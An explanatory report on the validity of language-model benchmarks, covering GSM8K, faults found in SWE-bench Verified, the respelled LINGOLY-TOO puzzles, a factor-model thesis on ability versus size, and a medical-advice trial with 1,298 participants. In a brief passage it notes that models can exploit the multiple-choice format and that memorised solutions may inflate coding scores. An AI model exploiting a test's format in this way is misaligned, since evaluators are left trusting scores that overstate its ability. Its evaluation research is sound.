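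GSM8K's makers used a large set of questions, ran their models several times and reported the standard deviations. Bean and colleagues credit them for this, since most makers did less. But repeated runs show only how consistent a model is on those questions, not how its score would change with a different selection, so a reader still needs the calculation above.

Keeping separate questions for the final score is good practice, but it can make the sample problem worse. The international network advises testers who adjust their prompts to do so on one part of a benchmark and take the final score from another, typically 20–30% of the questions. This prevents them from tailoring the prompts to the questions used for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 problems, it leaves only 100 to 150 for that score, too few to distinguish models that perform similarly. The network says the percentages are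 a rule of thumb.

Bean and colleagues give confidence intervals as an example of something that may be too expensive. Running a costly model many times can be, but the intervals above can be worked out with a calculator. A formal test adds little when the gap between scores is huge, such as 50% against 90% on 200 questions. If people grade the answers, the checklist also includes describing who they were and how much their ratings varied. Raters may disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and an average would hide that.

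### Analyse the errors

An error analysis means reading the wrong answers and sorting them by cause. If models fail because they lack the ability being tested, that supports the benchmark, but if they fail for some other reason, the benchmark probably needs changing. GSM8K's makers did not do an error analysis, but other researchers have since classified models' mistakes on it and used the results to improve later models.

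OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was an error analysis too, though it came 18 months after the benchmark's release. It covered 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. The tests for one problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark tests for all three but describes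 only one.

OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The highest score at the time of OpenAI's announcement was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

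Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects do not fully cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original solution can also reproduce the function name the tests require. The highest rankings may therefore reflect memorization more than programming skill.

Few benchmark makers can afford six engineers per problem, but most can read a few dozen wrong answers before publishing, and they have little excuse for skipping that. In the full checklist, the item on running experiments or suggesting ways to improve models' scores on the benchmark seems out of place. This may be useful research, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark is valid, and Bean and colleagues warn that repeated efforts to raise a score can leave models specially adapted to the test.

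### Justify construct validity

The last recommendation is that makers justify every step from the definition to the final claim. They should explain why the task and metric suit the phenomenon, how the benchmark relates to real uses and to similar benchmarks, and what compromises they made. This takes perhaps a page or two, and if makers skip it, every later user has to construct the argument alone.

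Good sampling and statistics cannot replace this argument. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that the validity conditions language-model researchers know best are statistical, such as having enough questions and a representative selection. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted a theoretical reason for the choice of task, the questions and what counts as an error. The makers of a benchmark could collect thousands of well-sampled, uncontaminated word problems without giving any reason to think that word problems measure reasoning.

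One compromise that makers should discuss is between realism and easy scoring. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but models can exploit the format, and people rarely ask models multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers are more realistic but harder to mark. The international network warns that automating scoring can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily mark instead of what they wanted to know.

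METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, measured the effect of this compromise on SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each solution. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

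METR also gave the maintainers human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. Adjusted for that approval rate, the models' success rate averaged 24 points below their automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. It also cautions that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latest in its study, might have different results.

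METR's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's on one point. For 27 problems, the maintainers reviewed some solutions that had failed the automated tests, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. OpenAI found that most of the difficult problems it audited had tests or descriptions so flawed that a correct solution could fail. Both findings can be right, because a solution that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, and 27 problems from three projects is a small sample. It remains unclear how often the unfair tests changed a model's result.

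Human review is therefore more realistic than automated tests, but it is also noisy and expensive, and METR's maintainers covered only 95 of the 500 problems. For many benchmarks, it would be sensible to score every answer automatically and have people check a sample to see how far the automated scores can be trusted.

GSM8K's makers explained how their problems improved on earlier mathematics datasets in quality and scale, but did not discuss how solving such problems relates to logical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues therefore conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly so for logical reasoning. They add that contamination has probably raised scores over time, and that the makers could have partly prevented this.

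This verdict seems fair, but reaching it took judgment as well as the checklist. The eight recommendations don't specify how to weigh a missing error analysis against careful question writing, and another reader could reasonably be stricter. The verdict also depends on which model is being tested. A GSM8K score from 2021 is better evidence of mathematical ability than the same score from a model trained after the questions had spread across the internet.

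### Who has adopted the checklist

The international network's guidance, published in July 2026, is the clearest sign that the checklist has been adopted. Its advice on deciding what to measure includes all three checklist items on defining the phenomenon and all four on justifying validity, with only small changes. Both documents contain the phrase "a clear rationale for the choice of tasks and metrics", and the overlap is too close to be a coincidence. One possible link is the UK AI Security Institute, which had co-authors on the Oxford review. The UK also coordinates the network, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

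The network's document gives non-binding advice to outside organisations that test models using existing benchmarks, and it doesn't cover how to build new ones. The network has therefore adopted part of the checklist for choosing and judging benchmarks, although Bean and colleagues wrote it mainly for people who make them.

Conferences have moved in a similar direction without adopting the checklist. In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) renamed the section that accepts benchmark papers "Evaluations & Datasets" and broadened its purpose. Authors must now state what claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. This is close to the recommendation on justifying validity, but the call for papers does not mention the Oxford work, and other researchers had long asked for much the same. Bean and colleagues had also urged conference reviewers to ask for uncertainty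 estimates with every new benchmark. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, reviewers of benchmark papers should examine the task design, the selection of items and whether models have outgrown or overfitted the test, but the specific advice on such papers does not mention uncertainty estimates.

Some benchmark makers have started to use the recommendations in their arguments. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding relevant legal texts, takes its definition of construct validity from Bean and colleagues. It also cites their advice when criticising earlier benchmarks for how they sampled questions and for not defining the phenomenon they were testing. Citing the recommendations is much less work than completing the checklist, and nobody seems to have counted how many new benchmark papers include a completed one.

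## How to tell an ability apart from memory and model size

Under the checklist, benchmark makers should measure only the phenomenon they mean to test. Irrelevant influences such as answer format are fairly simple to correct for, but memory and model size are harder. A model may answer a reasoning question from memory, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a high score may be poor evidence of any particular ability. Researchers in Mahdi's lab have tried to remove the influence of memory by designing better questions, and the influence of size by statistical modelling.

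### Puzzles in little-known languages

LINGOLY, a benchmark Bean and others released in 2024, takes its puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations. The solver works out the grammar from these examples and then translates something new, without needing to know the language or any linguistics. According to *LingBench++* (2025), a similar benchmark, LINGOLY has 1,133 items in more than 90 languages. Most are low-resource languages, which have little text online for a model to learn from.

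A model could still get the answers without reasoning. It may have seen the puzzle, because the olympiad publishes old papers and solutions on its website. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this memorisation in *LINGOLY-TOO* and distinguish it from knowledge, where the model has never seen the puzzle but has learned some of the language.

LINGOLY includes a no-context control, in which the tester deletes the example translations and asks the same questions. Without the examples, a solver can't reason out the answers, so any correct ones must come from memorisation, knowledge or luck. When Khouja and colleagues ran this control, OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*.

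The control detects only knowledge that a model can use without the puzzle's examples. A model that cannot translate a Welsh sentence without them may still do better on a Welsh puzzle than on an equally hard puzzle in a language it has never encountered, because it can combine the examples with the little Welsh it has learned.

### Changing the spelling but not the logic

Khouja and colleagues respelled the puzzles to deal with partial knowledge. In an invented example, the solver sees three nouns with their plurals and has to give the plural of a fourth.

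| Meaning | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dogs | tibe, tibeli | nuso, nusodu |
| bird, birds | duno, dunolu | ribe, ribedi |
| river, rivers | sebi, sebili | gosu, gosudu |
| stone, stones | goru, ? | leti, ? |

In the original spelling, the plural ending is *-li* after *e* or *i* and *-lu* after *o* or *u*, so "stones" is *gorulu*. The new spelling swaps *e* with *o* and *i* with *u*, and replaces each consonant with another one from the puzzle. The ending is now *-du* after *o* or *u* and *-di* after *e* or *i*, so "stones" is *letidi*. Each step takes the same reasoning as before, but already knowing the word *gorulu* would not help.

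The letters cannot be shuffled at random, because some puzzles depend on pairs of similar-sounding vowels. In a Turkish puzzle in the benchmark, the suffix for "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and *-süz* or *-sız* after other vowels. If the new spelling swapped *i* with *u* and left *e* and *o* alone, one ending would follow *e* and *u*, and another would follow *o* and *i*. Those pairs don't sound alike, so solvers would be much less likely to notice the rule. A respelling may therefore exchange one pair for another but must never split a pair.

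Khouja and colleagues wrote separate respelling rules for each of 82 puzzles. They removed the names of languages and places but kept loanwords that could help solvers, such as *bòkòsè*, "box", in a puzzle about the language Taa. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved every puzzle in it. LINGOLY-TOO has 6,995 question-and-answer pairs, including the original puzzles and up to six respellings of each.

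### How far the scores fell

Khouja and colleagues tested 15 model versions and gave credit only for exact answers. The best scores were about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the respelled ones. GPT-5, the top model, scored 0.81 on the easiest respelled puzzles and 0.31 on the hardest. When the researchers counted only its worst result across the spellings of each question, its overall score was 0.29. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, though the lowest of several noisy results will always be below their average, even if spelling has no effect on the solver's performance.

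There is good evidence that reasoning affects scores on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled puzzles when it could write out its working before answering and 0.30 when it could not. It presumably had the same stored knowledge both times.

There is also good evidence that respelling stops models from using what they already know about a language. In the no-context control, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the original puzzles and 0.02 on the respelled ones. With the examples restored, scores fell most in widely documented languages. The average score across all models fell by 0.59 on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. Among the harder puzzles, the drop was generally larger for languages with more speakers.

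Memorised answers cannot explain the whole gap. Khouja and colleagues obtained five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online, and respelling lowered scores on those too, from 0.25 to 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.16 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The sample is small, but all four models they tried did worse.

Another possible explanation is that strange spelling makes a puzzle harder even for a solver that doesn't know the language. Models read text in chunks called tokens, which they learn from ordinary spelling, and a respelled word may break into unhelpful ones. Khouja and colleagues tested this by making one multilingual model, Aya 23, read the puzzle language one character at a time. Its scores fell on both the original and respelled puzzles, and the gap between them remained. This is weak evidence against the token explanation, because Aya 23 scored below 0.09 to begin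 with and reading single characters was unfamiliar to it.

Khouja and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 172 adults who spoke only English each tried one of six easy puzzles, in either its original spelling or a new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. Few if any participants would have known languages such as Kabyle or Warlpiri, so the new spelling is unlikely to have caused the drop of 5.7 percentage points by hiding words they already knew. The drop could be due to the strangeness of the new spelling or to chance, since the p-value was 0.041 in one analysis and 0.059 in another.

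The paper gives two different figures for the models' average drop on the same six puzzles. In an appendix it is 12.8 points, about double the human drop. In the main text it is 8.6 points, and only 5.8 for reasoning models, which write out their working. If 5.8 is right, the strongest models lost no more than people did, and there is no sign that they had been relying on knowledge to solve these easy puzzles. The comparison is rough, because many participants scored close to what guessing would have given them. But it means that the overall fall from 0.59 to 0.48 does not cleanly measure how much knowledge had helped. The respelled score is probably the better estimate of reasoning ability, though it may be somewhat too low.

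### Newer models and unseen puzzles

The newest models in the LINGOLY-TOO results date from 2025, so the claim that the benchmark is far from saturated is probably out of date. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested later models on unpublished problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, whose contestants are the best students from national competitions. Olympiad jury members graded five systems by the rules they use for contestants, marking both explanations and answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

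The models could not have memorised these problems, but they could have known something about the languages. Sánchez and colleagues gave nine models a multiple-choice test on the five languages and their words. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 83% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 69%, but Opus had the higher automatic score on the olympiad problems, 75 against 52. Knowledge of the languages therefore probably does not explain why Opus was better at solving the problems.

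Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems. Opus's score fell by 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 15 to a gain of 10, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The test was also milder than the one in LINGOLY-TOO because the words kept their original spelling, so a model could still have recognised them.

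The jurors noticed that students tended to build one compact account of the whole language, while models often explained each question separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. In a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini proposed a wrong theory for several questions, then gave the right one when asked for it directly. The difference is partly due to the testers, who had asked for a separate explanation for every question. But the strongest models also missed broad patterns that some students found, which a score based only on final answers would not reveal.

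Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, refine the no-context control by deleting a single example from a puzzle. In one puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example sentence, so without that sentence a solver has no way to learn how to write "is". Of the 53 puzzles they examined, 46 had at least one such essential example.

The researchers told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to answer "N/A" if they lacked the information. Across 106 puzzles with a missing example, GPT-5.4 never abstained because of the deletion and Gemini did so twice. Claude did so 21 times, but about as often when the missing example was random as when it was essential. Gemini was also given the answer key and asked to judge which versions were unsolvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged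 unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

This is fair evidence that models seldom admit to missing information. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, which Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to have shown. They gave each model one attempt, so some rises in score are probably luck. A deletion also affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and the score won't change if the model was already getting those wrong. Because the researchers counted whole words, a solver could sometimes rebuild a "missing" word from parts that appear elsewhere.

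### Separating ability from size

Respelling a puzzle does not control for model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses this problem with statistics. Ryan Kearns, the second author of the benchmark review, wrote this master's thesis under Mahdi's supervision and released it in February 2026.

Psychologists have long inferred abilities from patterns in test scores. If people who do well on one arithmetic test also do well on others, but not especially well on vocabulary, a psychologist may suppose that an unobserved numerical ability lies behind the arithmetic scores. A latent factor model applies this idea to many tests at once:

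B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, with a row for each test and a column for each model. F holds each model's level on each unobserved ability, called a factor. L holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor is linked to each test. E is everything else that affects a score, such as a confusingly worded question.

Size largely determines how language models score on tests, which is not true of people. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac fitted a latent factor model to the scores of 591 language models and found one factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that factors like this mostly reflect model size.

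Computer scientists start from size instead. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. For benchmark scores, which cannot go above 100%, the curve is usually S-shaped. A more recent variant, observational scaling laws, replaces size with a few numbers that summarize the model's other scores. Principal component analysis produces these numbers. It has no equivalent of E, so the summary numbers also include the quirks of individual tests.

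Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the two approaches:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

- B′ is the table of benchmark scores after a transformation. Here it has 19 rows, one for each test, and 4,395 columns, one for each language model.
- L is again the table of loadings, linking the 19 tests to five factors.
- n is the list of the models' sizes, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. log is the natural logarithm.
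- w is a list of five numbers, one per factor, for how quickly that factor rises as log n rises.
- E is again the remaining error.

Taken literally, the equation makes all five factors multiples of the same number, log n, so they would not be separate abilities and could not distinguish two models of equal size. Kearns's explanation of the equation adds a residual, which lets a model's abilities differ from what its size predicts.

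The transformation turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. For each test,

B′ = β + (1/α) log[(B − c) / (1 − B)],

where B is the original score, c is the score expected from guessing, β reflects the test's difficulty and α how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a test with two options, c is 0.5. If β is 0 and α is 1, a rise from 75% to 77% adds 0.16 to the transformed score, and a rise from 95% to 97% adds 0.55. Differences near the ceiling therefore count for much more than they did before.

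Kearns took the scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. The 19 tests are subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. He fitted four versions of the statistical model, one for each combination of including or leaving out the transformation and model size.

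| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of the common variation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Original | Yes | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In Kearns's plain latent factor model, one factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tests share. In his full structured model, three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes from this comparison that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size. But the transformed scores give almost the same three factors when size is left out, so the transformation, not the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

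Other figures in the thesis also count against his interpretation. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the effect of size, so models that do well on one subtask tend to do well on others for reasons besides their size. The new factors are also about as closely tied to size as the old one. Size explains 47% of the variation in the old, supposedly illusory factor, and 38%, 55% and 42% in the three that replaced it. Kearns expects abilities to grow with size, so a link with size is no more reason to reject the old factor than the new ones.

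Including size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity. On the transformed scores, for example, the Akaike information criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This shows that size helps to explain scores, as most people already believed. But the measures of fit that ignore complexity all became slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict results on a new subtask. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated the factors from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models on the missing subtask to learn how the factors relate to it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone.

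Kearns reports that his structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), though he still describes the model as outperforming them. His test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same 19 subtasks, but on the published errors it also finds no significant difference (p of about 0.18). About 70% of the average gain comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, where the error was 5.879 for the structured model and 10.087 for observational scaling laws. Without that subtask, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 subtasks and the larger on seven.

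The comparison with size alone is much more convincing, because both the structured model and observational scaling laws beat size alone on all 19 subtasks. A model's results on other tests therefore contain information about its abilities that its size does not. This is probably the most secure finding in the thesis.

The meaning of the three factors is less clear. Kearns links one to simple counting and parsing, one to common sense and sarcasm, and one to tracking a situation over several steps. He chose these descriptions after seeing which subtasks went together, and acknowledges that a stricter study would state the expected abilities before testing for them. All the subtasks were multiple-choice, so the factors may partly reflect skill with that format. The sample may also contain many near-copies, because Kearns dropped only models with missing results, whereas Ilić and Gignac cut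 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591, partly to remove redundant models. The thesis offers a promising way to include size in the analysis, but it does not establish Kearns's claim that the model extracts "interpretable and generalisable capabilities".

### When does a model reason?

Even if a factor passed every statistical check, it might not be what people mean by reasoning. Philosophers of psychology disagree about how to settle whether it is. Timo Freiesleben, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

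Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, in which an ability gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to observable results. Before claiming that a model reasons, researchers would have to write down that network and check that scores fit it. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Scores for continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning several steps ahead should correlate with each other and relate as expected to other abilities such as working memory. If they do, a model that scores well on these tests could count as a good reasoner.

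Current benchmarks do not meet this standard. Desai and colleagues found that two reasoning tests often agreed no better than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard scores into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for language models may differ from the human one. That is sensible, but passing the test means little if researchers can redraw the network whenever the scores don't fit. They would need to settle on each new version before collecting the scores that test it.

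The stricter causal account, which Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To say that a model reasons, researchers would need to find something inside it that produces good answers across many kinds of reasoning problem. Damaging that part should make the model worse at all those problems while leaving its factual knowledge mostly intact.

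Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or a method for addition. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to rule out all talk of models' abilities, as a strict supporter of the causal account might, because such talk helps people predict and evaluate what models do.

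The best reply for the causal account is that correlations alone cannot tell an ability apart from memory and model size. In Kearns's results, one dominant factor and three smaller ones both fitted the scores acceptably. Experiments can separate explanations that fit the same correlations, and they are easier to run on models than on people. LINGOLY-TOO is an experiment of this kind. It changes the spelling, keeps the logic and measures the effect, which reveals something about the causes of a right answer without anyone having to find reasoning inside the model.

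Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane developed the inferential account. They ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, and leave aside whether the ability exists. On this account, someone who says that a model reasons must state what they infer from its score, for example that it will find contradictions in contracts it has never seen, and support each step from the score to that conclusion. The Oxford checklist is closest to this account, because benchmark makers who follow it justify every step from definition to claim.

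Freiesleben objects that the inferential account explains too little about what reasoning is, and that it mixes the question of what a test measures with the ethics of using it. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical abilities usually need a nomological network. A supporter can answer that most people who rely on a score don't need a theory of reasoning. A law firm wants to know whether the model will find the contradictions, and even a perfect network of correlations would not show that. If the claim is narrow enough, the argument for it can be kept to a manageable breadth.

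Freiesleben's argument is strongest when applied to the broad claims that companies and researchers often make. To test whether a model "can reason", researchers must first say what reasoning includes and what it should correlate with. For narrower claims, the inferential account is enough and more practical. He accepts that the accounts can complement one another, and would use more of the inferential one once researchers have better theories of what models can do.

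What Claude Opus 4.8's olympiad result shows depends on which account is used. On the inferential account, it gives considerable support to the claim that the model can work out much of an unfamiliar language's grammar from a page of examples. A supporter of the nomological account would want to see how such results relate to the model's performance on syllogisms, planning and recall before calling this ability "reasoning". A supporter of the causal account would not call it that until someone had found out what in the model produced the answers.

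## How the medical trial with 1,298 people was run and what it found

In the olympiad and leaderboard tests, a model receives the whole problem and works on it alone. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach pain has to decide what to type, and then what to do about the reply. Human-in-the-loop evaluation includes those decisions: real people use the model, and researchers score the outcome they reach. Bean and colleagues tested medical advice this way and also recorded each model's model-alone score, which is its result when it gets the whole task without a user.

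### The ten patients

The researchers wrote ten vignettes, descriptions of a patient's case that participants treated as their own. They started from clinical summaries by NICE, a body that publishes guidance for doctors in the UK, and picked common conditions whose symptoms can be described without specialist vocabulary. These range from the common cold to subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The others are pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), pneumonia, gallstones, renal colic (typically pain from a kidney stone), ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus and allergic rhinitis.

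Each vignette describes the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, in that order. Much of the detail is deliberately irrelevant, so participants had to work out what mattered. The vignettes were new, so no model could have memorised them.

Three doctors revised each vignette until they all agreed on the best disposition, meaning the choice of what to do about the symptoms. The five options were based on the UK health service.

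| Disposition | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Self-care | The patient can manage without expert help |
| Routine GP appointment | The patient needs medical advice, but not urgently |
| Urgent primary care | The patient needs to see a professional urgently, but not in hospital |
| Accident and emergency (A&E) | The patient needs hospital treatment |
| Ambulance | The patient needs treatment on the way to hospital |

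Four other doctors then read the vignettes without knowing the intended answers. They listed the conditions that could explain each case, along with "red flag" conditions, the more serious possibilities. The researchers merged their lists into one reference list per vignette. In every case the doctors had included the intended condition, which is good evidence that the descriptions were clear. The seven doctors had practised for an average of 24 years.

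The dispositions had a less independent check than the diagnoses. The main article describes the four doctors as supplying only diagnoses, so the "right" disposition depends on three people who kept editing the text until they agreed.

### The participants and their task

Bean and colleagues recruited adults in the UK between 21 August and 14 October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant received £2.25. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each balanced to resemble the UK population.

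Participants in three of the arms talked to a language model. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, was the model the public was most likely to use. Llama 3, from Meta, has openly available weights, which makes it a likely base for specialised medical products. Command R+, from Cohere, searches the internet before it answers. Participants did not know which model they had. They had to send it at least one message per vignette, with no upper limit.

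The fourth arm was the control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The control group therefore had a good free source of medical information, and the result might be different in a country without one. Some participants did not follow their instructions, so strictly speaking, the trial measured the effect of telling people to use a model.

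Each participant was supposed to work through two vignettes and answer two questions about each. One was "What healthcare service do you need?", with the five dispositions as options. The other was why they had chosen that service, with an instruction to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Both questions stayed available during the conversation.

The researchers preregistered the trial by publishing its design and planned analysis before collecting data. They planned to have exactly 300 people in each arm, with two responses from each person. But connections to GPT-4o and Llama 3 began to time out, and the researchers replaced 98 people whose model had failed to reply. They replaced another 13 whom a software error at Prolific had placed in more than one arm. They then changed the stopping rule and collected 600 responses per arm, with no more than two from any one person.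 The article gives the number of people in each arm, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those numbers.

| Arm | Participants | Gave two responses | Gave one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 260 | 80 |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 257 | 86 |
| Command R+ | 314 | 286 | 28 |
| Own choice of source | 301 | 299 | 2 |

The change looks harmless because the researchers stopped at a fixed number of responses, not when the results looked good, which could have biased the trial. Replacing people whose model never replied probably favours the models slightly, because those people got no help from the chatbot. Uneven dropout is also unlikely to explain the results, since between 20 and 30 people in each arm left after seeing a vignette.

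The preregistered plan did not include tests of the models alone. The researchers added these later to help explain the human results, along with comparisons using exam questions and simulated patients. The comparison between model users and controls therefore has the strongest design. Most news coverage focused instead on the gap between the models alone and the people using them, which is still a useful comparison.

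### One vignette and its scoring

In the vignette about subarachnoid haemorrhage, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends on a Friday night. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, an article on the 2025 version of the study, looking down hurts, which is an important sign. The article also reports that the student drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, all of which could suggest a less serious cause. The right advice is to seek emergency care.

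Bean and colleagues illustrate the task with a participant who chooses urgent primary care "because the symptoms could mean meningitis". This answer counts as correct on conditions because meningitis is on the reference list, along with subarachnoid haemorrhage and cluster headache, but it is wrong on disposition because the student in the scenario needs emergency treatment.

A participant's answer on the condition can be marked correct without naming what the patient actually has, because any entry on the list counts. For the disposition, only one of the five options earns credit, and an answer one step away scores no better than one four steps away. This can penalise people who received good advice. For example, GPT-4o told one participant with this vignette to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, but A&E and ambulance are separate options and only one could be correct.

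### The main results

The researchers gave each vignette to each model 60 times and asked the two questions separately. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of tests and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) later fixed the axis labels on the chart of these scores without changing any results.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
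|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their own sources | about 47% | about the same as model users |

Controls were clearly better than model users at naming conditions. Bean and colleagues report that the controls' odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of model users, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. Odds are the share of people who succeed divided by the share who fail. If 33% of model users succeed, their odds are 0.33 / 0.67 ≈ 0.493. The controls' odds are then 1.76 × 0.493 ≈ 0.867, which is a success rate of 0.867 / 1.867, or about 46%. The 2025 version of the paper gave the actual figure as 47.0%, according to VentureBeat.

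VentureBeat reported that controls were "76% more likely" to identify the right conditions, but that figure is based on an odds ratio. Their success rate was 46%, about 40% higher than the other participants' 33%. Controls were also better at naming red-flag conditions, by a factor of 1.57. The article's wording is "times more likely", but this may also be an odds ratio, in which case the success rates differ by less than that factor.

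None of the three model arms differed significantly from the controls on disposition. Across all four arms, participants were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test results imply that each model arm was within about two percentage points of the control group. The margin of error on a difference between two arms is five to six points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but not a large one. If GPT-4o's users had matched the 64.7% the model scored on its own, they would have beaten the controls by around 20 points.

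In the abstract, Bean and colleagues describe model users as "no better than the control group" on both measures. That is accurate for dispositions (decisions about where to seek help) but understates the result for conditions, where model users did significantly worse. In a summary on the lab's website, they overstate the findings by writing that "people are better off not using chatbots". The trial did not find that people were better off either way on dispositions, which matter most to a patient.

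The models themselves got the disposition wrong 44% of the time, so it was also harder to get right than the 94.9% figure might suggest. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Mahdi says that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This fits the results for conditions well, but for dispositions a large part of the problem was that the models' own answers were unreliable. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, suggests a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. She says models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from the judgement that doctors develop through experience.

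People in all four arms tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, though GPT-4o's users may have done so slightly less. A randomly chosen response from the GPT-4o arm was more urgent than one from the control group 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value was 0.023 before accounting for the fact that the researchers made the same comparison for three models. Multiplying it by three, a common correction, gives 0.069. This evidence is too weak to establish a benefit, but it offers some reassurance that chatbots will not send large numbers of healthy people to hospital.

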